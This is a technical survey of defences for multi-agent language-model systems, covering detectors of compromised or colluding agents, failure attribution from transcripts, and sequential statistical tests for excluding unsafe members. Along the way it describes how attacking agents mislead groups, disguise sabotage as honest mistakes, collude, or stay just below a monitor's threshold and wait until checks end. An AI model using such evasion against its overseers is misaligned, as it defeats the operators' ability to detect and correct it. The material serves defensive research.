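These figures are weaker evidence that INFA-Guard identifies the right agents, since Zhou and colleagues report neither precision nor recall. GPT-4o rewrites the replies, and it is stronger than the agents' own model and is instructed to give the correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o answering the questions, whether or not INFA-Guard flagged the right agents.

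### Comparing activations with normal runs

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents AcMAS, a method that looks for signs of compromise in each agent's internal activations instead of its messages.

1. Run the agents on tasks without any attack. For each response, record the activations in the model's final layer at the last token.
2. Scale each of these lists of numbers to length one and average them. The result represents normal behavior.
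3. For each new response, record the same activations and measure their cosine distance from the average.
4. Flag the agent if the distance is above a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.12.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A threshold of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

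AcMAS scores each agent separately, so it doesn't need a record of who sent messages to whom or in what order. This is an advantage over graph methods, which usually assume that all agents act in rounds, because in many systems each agent acts whenever it has work to do.

Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with graph methods on five sets of attacks, using F1, which combines precision and recall. AcMAS averaged 0.94 when the agents acted in rounds and 0.93 when they didn't, while the graph methods fell from 0.72 with rounds to 0.38 without. The 0.72 is roughly the average for G-Safeguard alone, but the 0.38 seems to be an average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard alone averaged 0.43 without rounds, which is still very poor, since a detector that flagged every agent scored 0.49 in another of the paper's tests.

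AcMAS needs activations, so it works only on models the operator runs. Xu and colleagues tested four open models, but all the agents in a group ran on the same one. Activations from different models aren't comparable, so a mixed ensemble would need a separate average for each model. Xu and colleagues leave tests of mixed groups to future work.

Computing the normal average requires no examples of attacks, but Xu and colleagues needed them to set the threshold. They chose the value with the highest F1 on labelled data that included compromised agents. The best value ranged from 0.10 to 0.14 depending on the attack, and they used 0.12 throughout. With a threshold of 0.08, AcMAS flagged 12% of safe agents, and with 0.16 it missed 15% of compromised ones.

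With the chosen threshold, the false positive rate was between 4% and 7%. AcMAS checks every response, so even a 5% rate would produce about one false flag per task, on average, if eight safe agents each responded three times (24 checks).

### What an unusual activation means

A large distance from the average shows that an agent is processing something unusual, which may not be an attack. When Xu and colleagues computed the average on commonsense questions and then gave the agents tasks that involved tools, AcMAS flagged every safe agent. The table shows how the results changed as they added normal runs of the new task to the 100 runs of the old one.

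| Normal runs of the new task added | Safe agents flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 150 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 16% | 0.86 |
| 300 | 7% | 0.92 |

Replacing the old average takes only 50 to 100 runs, according to Xu and colleagues. That is practical for an ensemble that does one kind of work. But a general assistant may get a legal question followed by a programming task, so its operator would need either a separate average for each kind of task or one broad enough to cover them all. A broad average would probably make attacks harder to spot.

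The attackers may also have stood out because of their prompts. In Xu and colleagues' example of a memory attack, a normal agent gets only a question, while the attacker also gets background text and an instruction to convince the others of its answer. The activations at the last token reflect everything the model has read, so AcMAS may partly be detecting the longer prompt or the instruction to persuade. A fairer test would give some safe agents the same prompt with accurate background text. If AcMAS flagged those agents too, its high scores would be weak evidence that it detects malicious reasoning.

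AcMAS also can't be expected to identify a model that was unsafe from the start, because its baseline for normal behavior comes from that model's own earlier runs. If the model has a backdoor, those runs will look harmless as long as nobody triggers it. AcMAS might detect a change in activations when the trigger appears, but Xu and colleagues tested only attacks through prompts, tools and memory.

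An attacker that stays just below the threshold might also gradually pull the average that AcMAS treats as normal towards its own behavior. When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates this average after each round, giving a weight of 30% to the latest activations of agents it didn't flag. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to exploit this without getting caught, but they haven't tested it. Turning off the updates would prevent the attack but make detection less accurate. In one test with rounds, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without updates.

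### Questioning suspects

Instead of waiting for an agent to give itself away, an operator can ask it questions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, designed a method called AgentXposed for attackers that appear cooperative. These attackers use four strategies:

- arguing for a defensible but inferior solution
- shifting the discussion to a different problem
- presenting invented facts as common knowledge
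- delaying the work with unnecessary detail

In groups without a coordinator, one such agent reduced accuracy on programming tasks from 84% to 51% by shifting the problem. An agent that caused delay barely affected accuracy on general knowledge questions (83% instead of 85%), but it increased token use by 68%. Feedback on whether the final answer was right would hardly ever expose an agent that only causes delay.

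AgentXposed rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, such as honesty and conscientiousness, based on its role and early messages. If the ratings later change by more than a set amount, a language model asks the agent increasingly pointed questions, modeled on police interrogation. AgentXposed then updates the ratings and uses the size of the change to decide whether to name the agent as malicious. This could miss an agent that was malicious from its first message, because its ratings may change little, and could flag a safe agent whose tone changes under repeated questioning.

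Xie and colleagues report high detection accuracy against all six kinds of attacker they tried, which were the four above and two that made less effort to hide. Zhou and colleagues got mixed results when they used AgentXposed as a defense against other attacks. With GPT-4o mini agents, removing the agents it flagged reduced the success of tool attacks from 67.5% to 50.3% but raised attack success on school mathematics problems from 18.0% to 35.7%. The increase may have occurred because AgentXposed removed safe agents and left the attackers with more influence, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which agents it flagged.

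Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed *GroupGuard*, which combines monitoring with planted tests, to detect collusion. A monitoring agent labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning one or just giving information. It then looks for three patterns: agents that endorse each other and attack anyone who disagrees, agents that jointly discredit one target, and a clique that rejects everything outsiders say.

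Safe agents can produce some of these patterns too. If three safe agents agree on the right answer and challenge two attackers, they also support each other and criticize the rest. So GroupGuard gives the suspects multiple-choice questions whose options range from harmless to malicious. It selects the questions in advance by simulating agents known to be safe or malicious and keeping the questions that best separate the two. If a suspect fails, GroupGuard cuts that agent's outgoing links.

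Tao and colleagues tested GroupGuard on groups of five agents, two of them attackers, with three models and three kinds of collusion. Its average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% across the nine combinations. It beat G-Safeguard in eight of them, by at most 2.4 percentage points. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, calling every agent safe would score 60%, so the lower results aren't much better.

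Adding the planted questions to monitoring raised accuracy from 63.4% to 83.2% against agents that endorse each other's false claims. But a capable attacker may recognize a planted question and avoid detection by choosing the harmless option.

### Prompted attackers

The attackers in these tests were mostly ordinary models that researchers had told to misbehave or had given false information. This is a reasonable way to study prompt injection and poisoned memories, which are real threats, but it is a much weaker test of whether a detector can catch a model that has learned to hide its intentions.

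A prompted attacker usually pursues its goal in every message, so it leaves plenty of evidence. It also has no reason to avoid a particular detector unless its instructions mention one. Tao and colleagues used attackers that followed the same three strategies GroupGuard looks for. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learned from labelled examples of attacks, and their high scores may depend on the test attacks being similar to those examples. The attackers in *Who's the Mole?* came closest to hiding their intentions, but they also followed prompts, and the same researchers designed both the attacks and the detector.

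There were also many attackers, three among eight agents, so a flag chosen at random would be correct 37.5% of the time. Most real ensembles probably contain no attacker on most days. Xu and colleagues did vary the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40%, but their main results are averages over that range, so they don't show how AcMAS performs when every agent is safe.

A more convincing test would train an attacker against the detector, rewarding the attacker for misleading the group without being flagged. It would also include many runs with no attacker, and give safe agents the same unusual prompts, tools and background documents as the attackers. High scores on this test would be good evidence that a detector responds to malicious behavior rather than to the way researchers set up the attack.

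## Tracing a failure to the responsible agent in a transcript

Operators often learn that a team of agents got a task wrong only after the run has ended, when the main evidence is the transcript. Failure attribution means using the transcript to identify the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. A step is usually one message or action by one agent.

The responsible agent is hard to identify because errors spread. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a made-up fact or a misrouted message can pass through several rounds and cause further failures that hide the original one. The agent that gives the wrong answer may only have relied on what another agent sent it.

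### The decisive step

Most of this research uses one definition. Take a failed run, correct the action at one step, keep everything before it the same and let the agents continue from there. If the run now succeeds, that step was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the target is the earliest, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, call the root cause:

root cause = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

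The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose three agents have to find out how much a museum's adult ticket price rose between 2019 and 2024. The price page lists adult tickets at €12 in 2019 and €18 in 2024, so the right answer is €6. The page also lists student tickets at €15 in 2024.

| Step | Agent | What it receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | The price page | Adult tickets cost €12 in 2019 and €15 in 2024 |
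| 2 | Analyst | The Searcher's message | The price rose by €3 |
| 3 | Reviewer | The price page and both messages | Checked, the answer is €3 |

The Reviewer gives the wrong answer, but the error began at step 1, when the Searcher read the student price. The Analyst subtracted correctly using the numbers it received. If we correct step 1, the Analyst calculates €6 and the Reviewer confirms it. Writing €6 at step 2 or step 3 would also have corrected the final answer. The definition needs the word "earliest" because replacing the last message with the right answer corrects almost any run.

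Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method names the same agent as the benchmark's label, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. A method that blames the Reviewer here is wrong by both measures. Agent-level accuracy is more useful to an operator deciding which member to distrust, but a method can name the right agent by luck, especially in a small team. Step-level accuracy is a better test of whether the method found the error.

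When a benchmark allows several agents to be at fault, some metrics can make a useless method look as good as a real one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent on one such benchmark, Aegis. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 50.0% for GPT-4.1 and 49.2% for the rule, but GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

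### The first benchmark

Who&When introduced the task in 2025 with 184 logs of failed runs. Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, produced 58 of them, and the other 126 came from teams that the CaptainAgent system assembled automatically. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and decisive step for each log. They judged what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the agents.

The benchmark came with three simple methods.

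- **All-at-once:** a language model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model goes through the log in order and stops at the first step it considers the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step is left.

The table gives early results, obtained without the correct answer to the task, that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

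| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All-at-once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step-by-step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

On the CaptainAgent logs, all three methods found the right step less often than a random choice would. All-at-once was much better than the others at naming the responsible agent, possibly because it takes later steps into account. Jin and colleagues note that a root cause can look plausible until its consequences appear several steps later.

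### Replaying the run with one action changed

An operator who can restart the system from any point can test the definition directly.

1. Pick a suspicious step from the log.
2. Restore the system to its state just before that step.
3. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one.
4. Let the agents continue, and check whether the task now succeeds.
5. Repeat for other suspects, and blame the earliest step whose correction saves the run.

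Replaying a run with a corrected action requires a correct action to substitute and a way to recognize success. A replay may also succeed by chance. If the team would succeed 30% of the time when continuing unchanged from the same point, one successful replay is weak evidence that the correction made the difference. The operator should replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates.

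*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, each run with an environment for restarting it. An agent searched the log for suspect steps, then checked them by rerunning the system. The reported percentages imply that replay increased the number of correctly located steps from 67 to 73, a small gain for a test so close to the definition. Replay can only confirm a step that the agent already suspects, and the benchmark's labels are human judgments that follow a slightly different definition.

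Replay can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* (2026) uses replay and planted errors to label failed runs automatically, then trains a small model on the labeled runs. That model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%, and it can analyze new failures without replaying them.

### Modelling how the error spread

Liao and colleagues try to reconstruct the error's path from the log alone. Their method, EMFA, has five stages.

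1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. Divide the log into subtasks and record which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. Trace the information behind the failure backwards, then go forwards along the same links and mark where an error enters, changes, passes on or gets corrected. Also look for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves without progress.
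4. Shortlist up to two suspects from the error's path and up to two from the loops.
5. Have a language model judge which correction would have prevented the failure, and blame that step.

In the museum example, EMFA would start from the Reviewer's €3 and trace it back through the Analyst's subtraction to the Searcher's €15, where the error entered. In the last stage, the model predicts the corrected run without executing it, which takes less compute than replay but relies on the model's judgment. Without loops, step-level accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

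Tracing information to its source does not always show where an error was introduced. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A method that blamed the source of the answer would have blamed the program.

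BLADE examines handoffs, the points where one step uses something from an earlier one. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on and checks at most two of these handoffs per step. A model labels each checked handoff by whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The model then reads the whole log together with these findings and selects a step as responsible for the failure, which can be one that the handoff checks didn't flag.

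Giving the model only the dependencies between steps changed its step-level accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points compared with all-at-once. Adding the findings about handoffs raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of logs where Guo and colleagues tested this. The whole procedure cost about $1.90 for 1,228 logs.

ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, feeds the log into a separate language model, records that model's activations at each step, and trains a network on them to rank the steps. Because it doesn't need the agents' own activations, it can also analyze logs from commercial agents. On Who&When, ReCast ranked the right step first more often than the strongest competing method, by 9.19 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs and 5.65 on the others.

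### Accuracy in 2026

The next table gives results for errors that agents made on their own and errors that researchers planted. The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), the much larger successor to the first benchmark. Its DyLAN agents debate, and its MetaGPT agents work in a pipeline.

| Logs | Errors | Method | Correct answer supplied | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Agents' own | EMFA | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
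| Who&When, Magentic-One | Agents' own | BLADE | No | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Agents' own | EMFA | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Agents' own | BLADE | No | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' own | Replay | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' own | Replay | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | BLADE | No | 84.0% | 80.9% |
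| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | BLADE | No | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | BLADE | No | 65.4% | 65.4% |

When agents make their own errors, the best methods identify the responsible agent about two-thirds of the time and the decisive step between a quarter and a half of the time. Small differences between methods mean little. For example, on the 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When, EMFA found one more decisive step than BLADE, and plain binary search with BLADE's model found as many as BLADE.

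Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models, not better methods. BLADE runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of free text. With Jev, the all-at-once method found the right step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent logs, compared with 15.9% in the early results. That matches the result of EMFA with all five of its stages on the older GPT-4o. But EMFA did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had designed its prompts around GPT-4o.

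### What the log has to contain

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the museum example, such a log would omit the price page. A reader would see a price of €15 followed by correct arithmetic, and couldn't tell which agent was responsible. Chen and colleagues estimate that missing inputs prevent developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

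TraceElephant also records the inputs, along with metadata such as the task, the agents' prompts and the system's design. The table shows the results of hiding parts of this record from an agent that searches the log without replay, as tested by Chen and colleagues. The agent had access to the task's correct answer in all four cases.

| What the agent could see | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
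|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

The reported accuracy improvement of up to 76% from full logs is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Withholding the correct answer had a smaller effect, reducing agent-level accuracy from 65.9% to 59.1% and step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. An operator who wants to trace failures should therefore store every agent's full input from the start.

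### Experts disagree about who is responsible

TraceElephant also assigns responsibility differently. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, Chen and colleagues hold that agent responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then. In the museum example, the Reviewer had the price page and was supposed to check the figures, so the Searcher is responsible under Who&When's definition and the Reviewer under TraceElephant's. A developer may well learn more from the second answer, since a better reviewer would catch other errors too. But if the Searcher had lied, an operator who relied on that answer to find an unsafe member would accuse the wrong agent.

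Experts also differ when they work under the same instructions. For TraceElephant, Krippendorff's alpha before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether a failure always has a single culprit. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs. They marked every step that contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one expert expected the agents to start by searching the web, another considered it acceptable to start by writing code, and the two blamed different steps.

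MP-Bench ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, which keeps these differences. If all three experts marked the Searcher's step in the museum log and two marked the Reviewer's, the scores would be 100% and 67%. In and colleagues found that models sampled several times produced many of the experts' explanations. They conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks came from requiring a single right answer, not from weak models. That is probably part of the reason, but a model that can name several steps also has more chances to match an expert, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

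Disagreement among experts limits the accuracy any method can reach. Suppose each of three experts names one step per log, and they split two to one on 60% of logs and all agree on the rest. A pair of experts would then agree on 60% of logs on average. A method that always chose the majority's step would match a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time, and no method could do better. If all three experts named different steps in the split logs, the limit would be 60%. Experts can settle on a single label through discussion, but the answers they reject may still be reasonable.

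People seem to agree more on simpler questions. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 89.1% agreement among the annotators of a dataset of 8,509 steps, each marked as correct, neutral or incorrect. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the alphas. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.929 for sorting failures on a software engineering benchmark into categories that include faults in the task itself. Weaker models made the systematic mistake of blaming the task for failures that were the agent's fault.

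An operator may therefore get more reliable evidence by asking whether each agent acted correctly given what it had received. In the museum log, the Analyst did, but the Searcher and the Reviewer did not. The operator can conclude this without deciding which of those two caused the failure.

### Planted errors

*Who&When Pro* creates its own failures, so it doesn't need expert labels. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then causes an error there. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. According to Xu and Gao, the error comes from an instruction added to the agent's prompt at that step.

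Planted errors appear to be much easier to find than natural ones. In Magentic-One runs, BLADE located 80.9% of planted errors and 31.0% of the errors that agents made on their own. Log length may explain some of the gap, since many of the natural logs are long. But BLADE's findings about handoffs were also far less informative for natural errors. When BLADE found that an agent had misused its source, that step was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One runs and 11.9% of the time in Who&When.

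Planting an error can also leave traces unrelated to the mistake. Magentic-One keeps a record of the instructions its coordinating agent gives. In 636 of 811 planted runs, the planted message was the only one that differed from this record. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing BLADE, but a method with access to it could score well by finding the mismatch, without analyzing the failure.

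Xu and Gao found similar clues in the text. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that takes one step of the agent's reasoning as input, without the task or the other steps. It identified the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of runs of another. GPT-4.1, given whole logs, scored 58.8% on the first system. The classifier may succeed because the mistakes are stated openly in the planted steps or because the wording of those steps reveals the added instruction. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

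In the first system, the logs also contained no reasoning after the planted error, and models trained on them learned to rely on the missing reasoning. Four of these models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps and left the error in place.

The AFTraj benchmark includes both kinds of failure, which makes the difference easy to see. The table shows how often four methods identified the right step.

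| Method | Planted errors (108) | Agents' own errors (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on a model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The two trained classifiers did far worse on the agents' own errors than on planted ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better. The type of task could explain part of this, because every coding failure in the set was planted and most of the natural failures came from other work.

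### When the fault is deliberate

A planted error differs from sabotage because the agent has no reason to hide it, as with the prompted attackers described earlier. A saboteur would try to make its errors look like honest mistakes, so accuracy on natural failures is probably the better guide to how often these methods would catch a saboteur. Even a correct attribution doesn't show whether the agent intended the error. The museum log looks the same whether the Searcher misread the page or lied about it, and the two could be distinguished only by a pattern over many runs.

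The definition of the decisive step also fails when agents collude. Suppose the Searcher and the Analyst are both unsafe, and the Analyst reports €3 whatever it receives. Correcting step 1 no longer fixes the run, because the Analyst still reports €3, but correcting step 2 does. The earliest decisive error is therefore attributed to the Analyst and not to the Searcher, even though the Searcher gave a false output first.

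The operator would expose the pair by replacing both agents entirely, instead of replacing single actions. If the operator replaces only the Searcher with a trusted agent, the Analyst still reports €3. A trusted Analyst working with the original Searcher subtracts correctly but starts from the false €15. The run succeeds only when both agents are trusted, so the Shapley value described earlier would divide the blame equally between them. A team of ten has 45 pairs to test, and each pair needs several reruns.

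All of these methods also start from a run already known to have failed, so they can't trace a planted security hole until someone discovers it.

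## Deciding whether the evidence justifies excluding a member

Before excluding a member, the operator has to decide whether the evidence against it is strong enough, which depends first on how reliable the evaluators' verdicts are. The feedback algorithm in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* assumes each verdict is correct, but real evaluators make mistakes. If unsafe outputs are rare enough, most of the outputs they flag will be safe.

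### When the verdict is wrong

Suppose 0.5% of an ensemble's outputs are unsafe, and the evaluator catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 45 unsafe ones and 199 safe ones. Only 18% of the flagged outputs are unsafe, so most of the blame assigned to members is for safe outputs that were wrongly flagged.

Knowing which member wrote each output doesn't solve this. Suppose ten members write equal shares of the outputs. Nine have an unsafe rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 4.1%, so the overall rate is again 0.5%. Then 77% of the flags fall on safe members. The unsafe member still stands out over time, because the evaluator flags 5.6% of its outputs and 2.1% of each safe member's.

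Measured error rates are often worse than in this example. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and found that YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the most balanced on final responses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on a curated set of violations and on instructions that attackers had injected into agents' tasks. *ExpGuard* (2026) measured how much the same classifier catches in finance, medicine and law when it may flag only 1% of safe responses. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language-model judge with human verdicts on 500 outputs. The table's last column is calculated from these results, assuming that 0.5% of outputs are unsafe.

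| Evaluator and test | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final responses | 10.6% | 14.8% | 3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, curated violations | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, injected instructions | 46% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, specialist responses | 51.9% | 1% | 19% |
| Language-model judge, 500 outputs | 1.6% | 13.7% | 3% |

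Evaluators can also miss violations more often than they flag acceptable responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found this pattern in Grok, Gemini and Fanar. An operator therefore has to measure both kinds of error.

Much lower false positive rates are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's jailbreak defense refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. In the example above, if an evaluator flagged 0.05% of safe outputs and caught 90% of unsafe ones, 90% of its flags would be correct.

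Evaluators do particularly badly on the outputs of models under attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 such outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) On a balanced selection of these outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

### Correcting for the evaluator's errors

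If the operator knows the evaluator's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes their average effect:

unsafe rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate)

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of transaction agents in production, argues for using this correction with language-model judges. For the unsafe member above, the correction gives (5.6% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 4.1%, the true rate.

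The formula can mislead if the evaluator's error rates differ between members. Suppose one safe member has an unusual style, and the evaluator flags 5% of its safe outputs instead of 2%. The formula then gives an unsafe rate of about 3.5% for that member, although the true rate is 0.1%. Such differences are realistic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges poor at spotting unsafe financial advice but better with explicit harms such as violence. An operator should therefore have people check a sample of each member's outputs to estimate the evaluator's error rates for that member.

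A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, 91% of the flags they agree on are correct. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language-model judges repeated 56% of another judge's errors on health questions, about twice as many as independent judges would. If the second evaluator repeated 56% of the first's false flags, only 27% of the flags they agree on would be correct.

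A person is probably a better second evaluator. Anthropic describes its next-generation constitutional classifiers as using a probe that needs little compute to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. An operator could similarly limit the work by having a person check only flagged outputs before they count against a member. In the example, that means 244 checks per 10,000 outputs.

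### Wald's sequential test

Even if every verdict is correct, one unsafe output is weak evidence that a member is unsafe, because safe members occasionally produce unsafe outputs too. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test for deciding after each observation whether to stop or continue. For example, an operator could use it to distinguish a safe member, with an unsafe rate of 1%, from an unsafe member, with a rate of 10%, while accepting a 5% chance of excluding a safe member and a 5% chance of keeping an unsafe one.

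1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After an unsafe output, multiply the ratio by 10, because an unsafe member is ten times as likely to produce one (10% against 1%).
3. After a safe output, multiply it by 10/11 (90% against 99%).
4. Flag the member if the ratio reaches 19, which is 95% divided by 5%. Clear it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise, wait for the next verdict.

Two unsafe outputs close together are enough to flag a member because they raise the ratio to 100. If the member has no earlier record, up to 17 safe outputs can come between them. Clearing a member takes 31 safe outputs in a row, or 56 if it has also produced one unsafe output.

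The actual chance of flagging a safe member is about 2.3%, below the 5% limit, because the last unsafe output usually raises the ratio far above 19. The chance of clearing an unsafe member is almost exactly 5%. On average, the test takes about 40 verdicts for a safe member and 24 for an unsafe one.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether a language-model agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the pass rate is still 90%. The paper gives 34 if the rate has fallen to 80%, but Wald's approximation gives about 54, so the sequential test saves about half the trials in both cases.

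The test also has to allow for evaluator error. The evaluator that catches 90% of unsafe outputs and flags 2% of safe ones will flag 2.9% of a safe member's outputs and 10.8% of an unsafe member's. Each flagged output then multiplies the ratio by 3.75 instead of 10. Flagging a member takes three flagged outputs close together, and clearing it takes 35 unflagged outputs in a row. An operator who kept the original rule would flag almost one safe member in four.

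### Testing every member

An operator usually tests all the members, so the chance of flagging at least one safe member is higher than in a single test. If the test independently flags each of ten safe members with probability 5%, that chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of members, so each of the ten gets 0.5%. The chance of any false flag is then at most 5%, even if the members' errors are correlated. In Wald's test, the ratio needed for a flag rises from 19 to 190, so a flag takes three unsafe outputs close together instead of two. Clearing a member takes 32 safe outputs in a row instead of 31. Each tenfold increase in the number of members adds only about one unsafe output to the number needed for a flag.

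### Monitoring without a fixed end

Wald's test ends when it flags or clears a member, but the member may change afterwards. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a stricter test can't solve this. If the pass is final and the attacker can see when it happens, the attacker can wait until then to change the system's behavior.

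Repeating an ordinary test every month isn't a good solution either. With a 5% error rate and fresh data each time, it has a 46% chance of flagging a safe member at least once in a year. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values also require a sample size fixed in advance, so checking them as data arrive invalidates the test.

Always-valid tests let the operator check the evidence after every verdict. The simplest is Wald's test without the lower boundary, according to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026). The operator flags a member when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%, and never formally clears a member.

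*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes this kind of evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the member is unsafe, at odds that are fair if it is safe. If the member is safe, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20. By this result, called Ville's inequality, flagging the member when the winnings reach $20 keeps the false flag rate to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee assumes that a safe member's chance of an unsafe output never exceeds 1%, whatever came before. A long run of unusually difficult prompts could break that assumption.

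Another weakness of the basic version, shared with Beta reputation, is that a good record protects a member that later turns bad. After 200 safe outputs, the ratio is so low that it takes ten unsafe outputs in a row to flag the member. The cumulative sum method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But the resets make false flags inevitable in the long run, and the guarantee covers only the average time between them. A threshold of 10,000 ensures an average of at least 10,000 verdicts before a false flag, and four unsafe outputs in a row are still enough to reach it.

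The other weakness is that the test is tuned to an unsafe rate of 10%. If a member's rate is below about 4%, its ratio tends to fall, so the test will probably miss a member that is unsafe 3% of the time. Averaging several ratios for different unsafe rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, fixes this, and the average has the same guarantee.

Singh tested a monitor of this kind against an attacker that could see the monitor's rule and current value. Once the evidence was strong enough, the monitor permanently withdrew permission to continue. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, partly because fewer tasks were run.

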